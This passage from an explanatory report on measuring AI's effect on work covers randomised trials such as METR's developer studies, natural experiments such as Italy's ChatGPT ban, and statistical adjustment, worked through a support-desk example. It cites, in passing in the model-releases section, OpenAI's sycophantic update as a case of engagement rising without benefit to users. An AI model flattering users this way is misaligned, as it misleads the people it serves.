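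The other remedy is to switch the assistant on and off for the whole desk in randomly chosen weeks, so that all agents are in the same condition at once. But over 12 weeks, the firm gets only six weeks with the assistant and six without, however many agents it employs. If the desk's average output has a week-to-week standard deviation of 3 tickets per agent, the smallest detectable effect is nearly 5 tickets per agent. Switching daily would provide more periods but increase carry-over, since one day's backlog becomes the next day's work.

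A firm that doesn't know whether interference matters can test for it by giving the assistant to nobody in some teams and to half the agents in others. If agents without access do worse in the mixed teams than in the teams with no assistant, those with access are probably taking work from them.

### METR's first trial: slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known example of randomising tasks. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

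In the trial, tasks took programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the large speed gains that people report in surveys.

The 19% is the effect of having access to AI, because programmers could choose not to use it on tasks where it was allowed. In the recordings Becker and colleagues labelled, programmers used AI on about 84% of those tasks. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. The trial also shows the value of collecting forecasts first. The raw difference in time was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks were by chance somewhat harder, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimate to 19%.

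The setting probably explains the slowdown. It was greater on tasks that programmers knew well, where they had least to gain from AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues say the results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial also had only sixteen programmers, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that other researchers repeating the trial elsewhere could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, if true effects varied between populations as much as they do in medical and economic trials. The trial is strong evidence that AI doesn't always speed up experts, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general. It also didn't test the far more capable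 agents of late 2026.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the trial's estimates.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
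|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the later results suggest modest speedups, although both intervals include zero. But more programmers were refusing to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

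Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did join told METR (2026) that they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts half of them to 9 hours and half to 4, an average saving of 35%. If the programmer withholds 30 of the tasks with large savings, the average saving on the other 70 is only 24%. The submitted tasks are still assigned at random, but the study misses many of the tasks where AI helps most.

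Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more serious than withholding a task beforehand, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks in that group will be shorter, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

Running agents in parallel also made the time measurements unreliable. A programmer might start an agent, spend 45 minutes on something unrelated, and then take 15 minutes to review the result. It isn't obvious whether the programmer should report 15 minutes or an hour. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

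METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these programmers. An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks could matter. It found a 6% speedup across the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD estimated a 20% speedup by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data. Those assumptions were chosen to favour a large speedup, but the people who stayed away could have gained even more than anyone who took part.

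METR considered several ways to redesign the trial. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would put off even more people and make the estimate less precise. Questionnaires are cheap, but METR (2026) warned in its May survey that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

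In November, METR reported a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that avoids the problem in another way. Everyone had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

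In this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't withhold tasks. But it compares two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Making a script run faster is also a goal that is unusually easy to measure, so the 1.8 figure may not apply to work where people disagree about what counts as better.

### Earlier coding trials at three companies

Before METR's trials, Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access was easier to randomise then because few programmers depended on AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that completed tasks rose by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced programmers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior programmers who knew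 their code well showed little or no speedup.

That pattern fits METR's first trial, in which every programmer was an expert on their own project. The difference in what the trials measured also matters. At Microsoft and Accenture, the researchers counted pull requests, and programmers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller requests. METR timed tasks that programmers had defined in advance.

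*Engineering Signals* reports that access raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. The overall estimate of 26% may be higher partly because it measures the effect on programmers who used the tool rather than on everyone offered it.

### Better patent drafts, uncertain learning

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested something that most trials leave out, whether people who work with AI become better at working without it. They randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms, giving 90 of them an AI drafting tool from Google for three months. The other 43 got no AI writing tool until the trial ended. A detailed Korean summary, 박정환's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the tasks:

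| Task | AI allowed? | Lawyers who finished (with access / without) | Effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | Access group only | 70 / 35 | +0.34 |
| Harder draft after 90 days | Access group only | 67 / 31 | +0.38 |
| Review of a flawed draft after 90 days | Nobody | 62 / 29 | +0.45 for senior lawyers, no average gain for junior ones |

Two attorneys from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. The improvement in drafts is fairly convincing. It appeared twice, on different inventions, and similar shares of the two groups finished each task, so dropouts probably don't explain it. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved their drafts the most.

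The finding about learning has attracted more attention. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers with access to AI had more strong scores and more weak ones when they worked without it.

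However, only 24 junior lawyers completed the review, and seven of them were in the group without access. With 17 people against 7, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the tool could have greatly helped or greatly harmed the average junior lawyer's learning. By the same calculation, the margin of error for the difference between senior and junior lawyers is about 1.0, more than twice the 0.45 in question. Statistical adjustments might narrow these margins, but the data can't reliably show that AI helped senior lawyers learn more than junior ones. The public registration mentions junior and expert lawyers but gives no cutoff between them.

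Other features limit how far the results apply. Google paid for the trial and employed six of the seven researchers, and all the firms did patent work for Google. Google also updated the tool several times during the trial, including a change to its main chat model, so lawyers who joined at different times got access to different versions. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

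Still, the design is worth copying. The support firm could end its own trial with a day on which nobody uses the assistant. If agents who had access do worse that day than agents who never had it, the firm knows it is trading some skill for speed. A usage log could never show this, because it doesn't record work done without AI.

### Why trials disagree

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. It put all the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The average effect of AI was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

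| Setting | Average effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 |
| Companies | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 (not statistically significant) |

Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, so AI needs little knowledge of an existing project, and the code doesn't have to pass a colleague's review. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but the laboratory studies also differed in their participants and outcomes. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller effects, averaging 0.08 compared with 0.50 for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

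The average of 0.33 is a poor forecast for any particular firm because results vary so much between studies that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. Maier and colleagues found no upward trend as models improved between 2022 and 2025, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. But with so few studies, most of them in different settings, their analysis could easily miss a real trend. None of the studies covers the agents programmers use now.

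Across ten studies, the average effect on learning was 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The effect depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam. Studies that allow this measure how well students perform with AI, which may be very different from what they have learned.

Trials of the same product can also find different effects because take-up differs. Suppose an AI tutor raises the test scores of students who use it by 0.3 standard deviations. In a school where teachers lead the sessions and 90% of students use the tutor, offering access raises the average score by 0.27 standard deviations.

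In a second school, students have to open the tutor themselves, and only 5% do. The effect of access there is 0.015, far too small for most school trials to detect. This result can help a school decide whether to buy the tutor and leave its use up to students, but it provides little evidence about the effect of regular use.

If a tutor helps the students who use it and doesn't affect the others, low take-up will shrink the average benefit towards zero but won't make it negative. Low take-up alone therefore couldn't explain a trial in which access lowered grades. Some students might have used the tutor instead of studying, or the tutor might have changed how instructors taught. Recording each student's use and testing everyone without AI before the final grade would help distinguish these explanations.

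## Natural experiments and staggered adoption

A firm that has already given its assistant to everyone can no longer randomise who gets access. But events outside users' control sometimes determine who has AI, such as when a regulator bans a chatbot, a service fails for an afternoon, or one firm's software contract comes up for renewal in March and another's in October. Such a natural experiment can substitute for randomisation if whatever decided who had AI was unrelated to how people's work would have changed without AI.

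The groups being compared don't have to start at the same level. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, it didn't matter whether Italian programmers were more or less productive than French ones, as long as the regulator didn't act because Italian programmers were about to speed up or slow down. A worker's own decision to sign up for an assistant is a much worse source of variation, since people often try a new tool just as they get busy.

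### Comparing changes

The support firm's ticketing system shows how many tickets a week each group resolved before and after the assistant arrived.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 users | 52 | 60 | +8 |
| 600 non-users | 43 | 45 | +2 |
| Gap | 9 | 15 | 6 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the assistant's effect on users by subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change, which gives 8 − 2 = 6 tickets. It assumes that without the assistant, the users' tickets would also have risen by 2, from 52 to 54.

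The calculation is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, an assumption called parallel trends. If users would have improved by 5 tickets anyway, perhaps because many were recent hires, the assistant added only 3, but the calculation still gives 6. It also assumes no anticipation. If users put off tickets before the launch because the assistant would make them easier, their earlier figure might be 50 instead of 52, and the estimate would rise to 8. Finally, it assumes no interference, or spillover, between the groups. If non-users resolve 44 tickets instead of 45 because users take the easy ones, the estimate is 7.

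An analyst can look for diverging trends by checking earlier quarters. If the users' lead was 5 tickets, then 7, then 9, it was already growing by 2 a quarter, and the assistant's effect is probably nearer 4 than 6. A steady lead is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out another change at the same time as the launch, such as a new bonus scheme. To check for anticipation, the analyst can drop the last few weeks before launch and see whether the estimate changes. To check for spillover, the analyst can see whether non-users who share a queue with users did worse than other non-users.

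### When groups adopt at different times

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the model for much of this work. It studied a call-centre company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents who were still waiting could serve as the comparison group for those who had it. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) notes that the setting was observational. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, describe the effects as mainly positive and stronger for less experienced workers. In any such rollout, a manager might start with the keenest teams or those struggling most, so the most useful check is whether the performance of early and late groups was following the same trend before anyone had the assistant.

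Staggered adoption also creates a problem for the standard regression, which estimates a usual level for each team, a shared level for each month, and a single effect of having the assistant. Suppose the assistant adds 2 tickets a week in a team's first month with it and 6 in the second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (adopts in month 2) | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| Team B (adopts in month 3) | 50 | 50 | 52 |

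The regression estimates an effect of zero, although the assistant helped both teams in every month they had it. Between months 1 and 2, team A gains 2 tickets relative to team B. Between months 2 and 3, team B adopts the assistant and gains 2, but the regression compares it with team A, which already has the assistant and gains 4. Team B therefore appears to lose 2 relative to team A, and the estimate is the average of 2 and −2, which is zero. If the effect had grown to 8 instead of 6, the estimate would have been −1.

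Newer estimators never use a team that already has the assistant as a comparison. One common version, by Borusyak and colleagues, estimates each team's usual level and each month's shared level from untreated observations only, uses them to predict what the treated teams would have done without the assistant, and averages the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. If a team C never adopts and stays at 50 tickets, this method correctly gives effects of 2, 6 and 2, an average of 3.3, while the standard regression gives 2. Without team C, every team has the assistant in month 3, so the newer method can estimate only the effect in month 2. Running both methods takes little extra work, and a large gap between their estimates suggests that the effect varies over time or between groups.

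### More code, but not much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applied a staggered design to 718 firms, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. The data come from Jellyfish, an analytics company, and cover January 2021 to March 2026. They contain about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work.

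| Change after a firm adopts | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira tasks and projects completed | No significant change | No significant change |

For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would hide a gain, and found no sign that they had.

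They trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 22. If agents raise the number written to 26, the team writes 30% more pull requests but finishes only 10% more. If the new code also needs more revision and reviewers can handle only 20, the team finishes no more than it did before.

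Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They combined public activity with Microsoft's usage logs for GitHub Copilot to find when each person first used an AI tool. Many programmers use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same months would include hidden users. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by matching each adopter with someone who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. But anything else that made programmers' output grow faster in the later year will look like an effect of AI.

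| Change 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unsupervised added commits worth another 34% of a programmer's earlier output.

These figures are averages of individual percentage changes, which gives less active programmers a lot of weight. If one programmer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% for the most active quarter.

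The paper's best safeguard is a placebo test. People tend to adopt tools at the start of a busy spell, so Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Commits were 14% higher in the long run after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, which the paper treats as no effect, and 23% higher after they started using Docker, a packaging tool that may have a real effect. So busy spells can't explain most of the 109% rise for agents. The 20% rise in releases is less certain. The paper reports much smaller effects for the placebo tools at every stage, but even a few points of bias would matter for an estimate that small.

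Demirer and colleagues also fitted a formula for how gains shrink between stages, much like the one Anthropic used for bottlenecks within a job. If output at one stage rises by a factor A, then:

Factor at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on input from the previous stage, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between that input and human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A 228% rise in lines of code is a factor of 3.28, for which the formula predicts a 55% rise in files changed, close to the 51% in the data. Even unlimited code would raise files changed by only 59%. This σ is lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's more pessimistic productivity scenario, although the paper presents the exercise as suggestive. AI may also write wordier code,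 which would inflate the 228% figure and leave a smaller gap between the rise in lines and the rise in files to explain. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion themselves, and that the pattern appears with autocomplete too.

Chen and Stratton find much smaller increases in code. They suggest this is because they average over everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who ignore the tool, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the share of engineers using agents would be about 18% based on commits (a 20% increase compared with 109%) but 4% based on lines of code (30% compared with 741%). The individual adopters on GitHub probably also differ from engineers whose employer bought the tool for them.

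Released software can still go unused. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. These time trends have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the paper.

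### Contract dates fixed in advance

Chen and Stratton assume that early, late and non-adopting firms would have followed similar paths if none had adopted. They argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub Enterprise, a platform for managing code, and found that adopters' software teams were already growing before they bought Copilot. In a simple regression, Copilot is associated with a 1.8% increase in the number of software engineers.

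To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's first contract review after Copilot's launch. Firms and GitHub had set these dates before the launch, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so a review works like a reminder in an encouragement trial. The review raised adoption within 12 months by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives −0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45, or a 36% fall in hiring at firms that adopted because of the review.

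The 95% interval for the fall runs from 3% to 65%, so it could be very small or very large. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of technical staff after a year. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

The 36% figure is valid only if reviews affected hiring through Copilot alone. A firm might, for example, use a review to cut its software budget and freeze hiring at the same time. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts is a good test, because Copilot doesn't do their work but a general freeze would affect them. Raymond and Dillon found no change in either, although accountants' hiring had shown signs of a different trend before the reviews (p = 0.04). The 12-month estimate also probably rests on a small comparison group, because contracts come up for review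 about once a year and few firms can still have been waiting for a review a year after the first ones.

### Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. The ban was sudden and unrelated to programmers' output. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over four working days before the ban and four after it.

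Overall, output didn't change significantly. Among people with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, the share active on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of roughly 23%. Their merge ratio, which reflects how many of their proposed changes project owners accepted, rose by 1.2 points from an average of 2.6%. Experienced users' output barely changed, though they may have closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with its mistakes or distracting them.

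These averages include people who never used ChatGPT. Suppose 30% of the less experienced group used it and a third of those got round the ban, so that only 20% of the group lost access. If the ban caused the whole 1.2-point rise, the merge ratio of those who lost access must have risen by 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 points, more than tripling. That is hard to believe, especially as GitHub Copilot stayed available. Some other difference between Italy and its neighbours that week could explain part of the rise. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for this by pretending that the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern. These tests are sensible, but four days on either side is very little data for detecting a drift.

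Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The two studies measure output differently, since Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly record whether someone did anything that day. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted actions instead, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The ban is therefore weak evidence for either a gain or a loss.

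Both estimates are harder to interpret because some people got around the ban. Italians' searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped after it began. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that use of bridges to Tor, an anonymity network, had already risen on the first working day. *Beyond Code* covers only the first week to limit this problem, but some people had evidently found a way around the ban by then. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound, which is reasonable if the people who got around the ban resemble those who didn't. But if the heaviest users were the first to install a VPN, the estimates mainly reflect the ban's effect on people who relied on ChatGPT least.

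The end of the ban offers a stronger test than any fake start date. If the ban caused the gap between Italy and its neighbours, the gap should close once access returns.

### Outages and a forced withdrawal

An outage shows how much people depend on a tool today, which can differ greatly from how much they gain from having it. The support desk agents who use the assistant resolve 12 tickets a day, and would resolve 10.8 if the firm had never bought it. If the assistant fails for all of Tuesday, they might resolve only 9, because they are out of practice with the manual and leave some tickets for later, and then 13.5 on Wednesday as they catch up. Tuesday's loss of 3 tickets is two and a half times the true daily benefit of 1.2. The net loss over both days is 1.5 tickets, which is much closer to that benefit.

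A study of an outage can also miss benefits, because agents keep what they have learned from the assistant while it is down, and a few hours without it can't show how it has changed hiring or training. Services may also fail because demand is unusually high, which makes those hours a poor basis for comparison. The best check is the output of people who never use the tool. If their output also fell during the outage, something besides the outage was affecting it.

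A much longer interruption began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Users could still use older Claude models or switch to a competitor's. Researchers could therefore use the withdrawal to study what the two models add over the next best option, but not what AI adds over no AI.

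Anthropic could compare accounts that had relied on the withdrawn models with accounts that used its other models, for example by the share of coding sessions that end with passing tests. It would also need to survey people who left for a rival. Outsiders could study public projects on GitHub, where Claude Code adds its name to some of its commits.

Having two dates helps, because success should fall on 12 June and recover on 1 July. But Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its newest model for general use, on 9 June, so there are only three days of earlier use for comparison, and many people would still have been trying it out then. The model's return in July is probably the better experiment, unless people had saved their hardest tasks for it.

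### Model releases

A release usually reaches everyone at once, so no group is left without the new model to compare against. METR got a sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations through a pilot programme for outside researchers. Anthropic chose the sample's window, in April and May 2026, because it straddled a release. The sample covers only consumer-plan users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

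Comparing the new model with the old one after the release would bring back self-selection. Suppose the average session saves 30 minutes before the release. Afterwards, half of all sessions use the new model and save 40 minutes, while the other half use the old one and save 26, because people moved their most suitable work to the new model. The gap between the models is 14 minutes, but the average over all sessions has risen by only 3 minutes, from 30 to 33. Dividing that rise by the share of sessions that switched, one half, gives a gain of 6 minutes per switched session.

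This calculation works only if the mix of people and tasks stayed the same after the release. METR can't check that person by person, because Anthropic's tool doesn't follow users over time. But METR could repeat the comparison with a fake release date a few weeks earlier. If sessions also improved by 3 minutes around the fake date, the release probably didn't cause the later improvement.

Demirer and colleagues used model releases to separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The model behind Copilot's autocomplete didn't change during the study, and its early users showed no such rise. This suggests that better models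 matter more than practice, although the data cover only a few weeks after the Opus 4.5 release.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), from Google, proposes a way to find a comparison group within a single release. New models rarely improve equally at everything. Suppose a release improves coding by 10 points and writing by 2. Someone who spent 80% of their earlier conversations on coding and the rest on writing gets an average improvement of 8.4 points, and someone who spent 20% on coding gets 3.6. If the first person's weekly conversations rise by 5.2 and the second's by 2.8, the difference of 2.4 conversations for 4.8 points of improvement implies an effect of 0.5 conversations per point. An advertising campaign that adds one conversation a week for everybody doesn't change this estimate, because it raises both figures equally.

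This method uses each person's mix of tasks from before the release. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered 81–88% of the true effect, and 102% after a correction for noise in the usage measurements (95% interval 92% to 111%). It recovered only 62% when it used the current mix instead, perhaps because people code more when the AI gets better at coding.

Synthetic data can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real users. The main danger is that something else, such as a rival's new coding tool, affects programmers and writers differently. An analyst should check whether programmers' use was already growing faster before the release. The outcome measured is engagement, which can rise without users being better off, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed.

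### Access thresholds

Some programmes give access to everyone above a cutoff, and people just above it should be very similar to people just below. Suppose the support firm offers its assistant to agents who score at least 70 on a product test. Agents who score 70 or 71 resolve an average of 51 tickets a week, and those who score 68 or 69 resolve 48. Each extra mark is normally associated with 0.3 more tickets, so the two-mark difference in average scores accounts for 0.6 tickets of the gap. The remaining 2.4 tickets are the effect of access for agents near the cutoff. Agents who score 40 or 95 might gain more or less.

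The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) describes a study by Hoffman, Boysel and colleagues that used an eligibility threshold for GitHub Copilot. The study followed more than 187,000 programmers from July 2022 to July 2024. MIT Sloan reports that those with access did more coding and fewer other tasks. This change in how they divided their work doesn't show that they produced more overall.

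The design fails if people can control which side of the cutoff they land on. If the firm's agents can retake the test until they pass, unusually many will score exactly 70, and they will be the most determined. Counting the agents just above and just below the cutoff would reveal this. The firm should also check whether agents just above 70 already had higher output than those just below it in the quarter before it introduced the assistant.

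### Randomness in the model's answers

A chatbot will often give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each answer as a "micro experiment" and uses this randomness to estimate how features of an answer affect users.

Suppose the support desk wants to know whether answers that include a checklist resolve more tickets. The assistant includes a checklist in 80% of answers about refunds and 20% of answers about complaints, with 100 tickets in each group.

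| | Resolved with a checklist | Resolved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 72 of 80 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Complaints | 10 of 20 (50%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All tickets | 82% | 53% |

Checklists appear to raise the success rate by 29 points, but within each kind of ticket they raise it by only 5. The gap is larger overall because the assistant uses checklists mostly for refunds, which are easier. If the firm knows how likely each answer was to contain a checklist, it can correct for this by giving more weight to tickets that got the less likely kind of answer. A complaint had a 20% chance of getting a checklist, so a complaint that got one counts as five tickets, while a refund that got one counts as 1.25. Refunds and complaints then have equal weight both with and without checklists, and the success rates become 70% with checklists and 65% without.

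In real logs, nearly every question is unique, so there are no groups like these. Athey and colleagues solve this by logging at least one other answer the model could have given, along with how likely it was compared with the one the user saw. A company can generate the extra answers later, in batches, if it has saved the original prompts and still has access to the same model. The company doesn't need to measure everything about the user that affects both the answer and the outcome.

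The estimate is for checklists as the model writes them. If answers with checklists also tend to be longer, the effect includes the extra length. That may be what a company needs to know before it instructs its model to use more checklists, but it doesn't show that checklists themselves are the cause. The method also compares only answers the model might give, so it can't show how agents would do without the assistant.

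The firm can test the method on something the answer couldn't have affected, such as the agent's years of experience. After weighting, experience should be about the same in both columns. If it isn't, the probabilities may be wrong, or experienced agents may be regenerating answers until they get a checklist.

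## Statistical adjustment when there is no experiment

Often nobody ran a trial, and no ban, outage or contract date affected who had the AI. An analyst can then compare users with non-users who look similar in the firm's records. This works only if the records contain everything that affects both who uses the AI and how well they do.

### Comparing users with similar non-users

Suppose half of the support firm's 1,000 agents are experienced. The assistant's 400 users include 300 of the 500 experienced agents and 100 of the 500 newer ones. Among non-users, experienced agents resolve 51 tickets a week and newer ones 42, which averages out at 45. An analyst can adjust for experience in three ways:

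- **Regression** estimates what experience is worth, here 51 − 42 = 9 tickets. Experienced agents make up 75% of users and 33% of non-users, so users would be ahead by 0.417 × 9 = 3.75 tickets anyway.
- **Matching** pairs each user with a non-user who has the same experience and compares their output.
- **Weighting** uses the probability p that someone with a given background uses the assistant, called the propensity score. Each non-user counts as p ÷ (1 − p) people. Experienced non-users (p = 0.6) count as 1.5 each and newer ones (p = 0.2) as 0.25, so the 600 non-users stand in for 300 experienced agents and 100 newer ones, the same mix as among users.

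All three methods estimate that users would have resolved 48.75 tickets without the assistant, so its estimated effect is 60 − 48.75 = 11.25 tickets. The methods can disagree when there are dozens of factors, but they all assume that among people who are alike on everything measured, whether someone uses the AI is unrelated to how they would have done without it. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness. It is false here, since the true effect on users is 6 tickets.

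The methods also need overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some comparable non-users. If everyone on the technical team uses the assistant, the data contain no record of how that team works without it. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other teams.

### What past output leaves out

Past output is usually better to adjust for than experience, because it reflects skill, motivation and workload together. Users were 9 tickets ahead in the quarter before the launch, but a single quarter's output also reflects luck. Suppose an agent who was 10 tickets above similar colleagues last quarter is typically only 7 above them this quarter. Regression then attributes 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 tickets of the current 15-ticket gap to past output, and the adjusted effect is 15 − 6.3 = 8.7 tickets.

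Adjusting for one quarter's output leaves 2.7 tickets of the 9-ticket baseline difference. These come from lasting advantages, such as motivation or an easier workload, that one quarter's output measures imprecisely. If the baseline difference was steady and luck was independent from quarter to quarter, adjusting for the average of four quarters would leave about 0.9 tickets.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the users' entire lead of 9 and gets the right answer because that lead is lasting. It would give the wrong answer if agents had signed up after an unusually bad quarter, because their output would probably have recovered without the assistant. Adjusting for past output works better in that case.

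### Adjusting for something AI changed

Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can bias even a randomised comparison, as the four-week ChatGPT trial showed. This mistake is easy to make with usage logs because they contain many measurements taken during use. Adjusting only for things measured before use began is usually safer.

Suppose an agent attempts 60 tickets a week without the assistant and 67 with it, and resolves 90% of them either way. The assistant adds about 6 resolved tickets a week. If the analyst adjusts for tickets attempted, the estimated effect disappears, because the assistant helps by enabling the agent to attempt more tickets. The estimate could turn negative, since agents who attempt 67 tickets without the assistant are probably unusually good.

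Adjusting for session length can distort a comparison between models in the same way. If a new model finishes routine tickets in 5 minutes instead of 20, most of its 20-minute sessions will involve hard tickets, so it will look worse than the old model among sessions of equal length.

### Heavier use and better results

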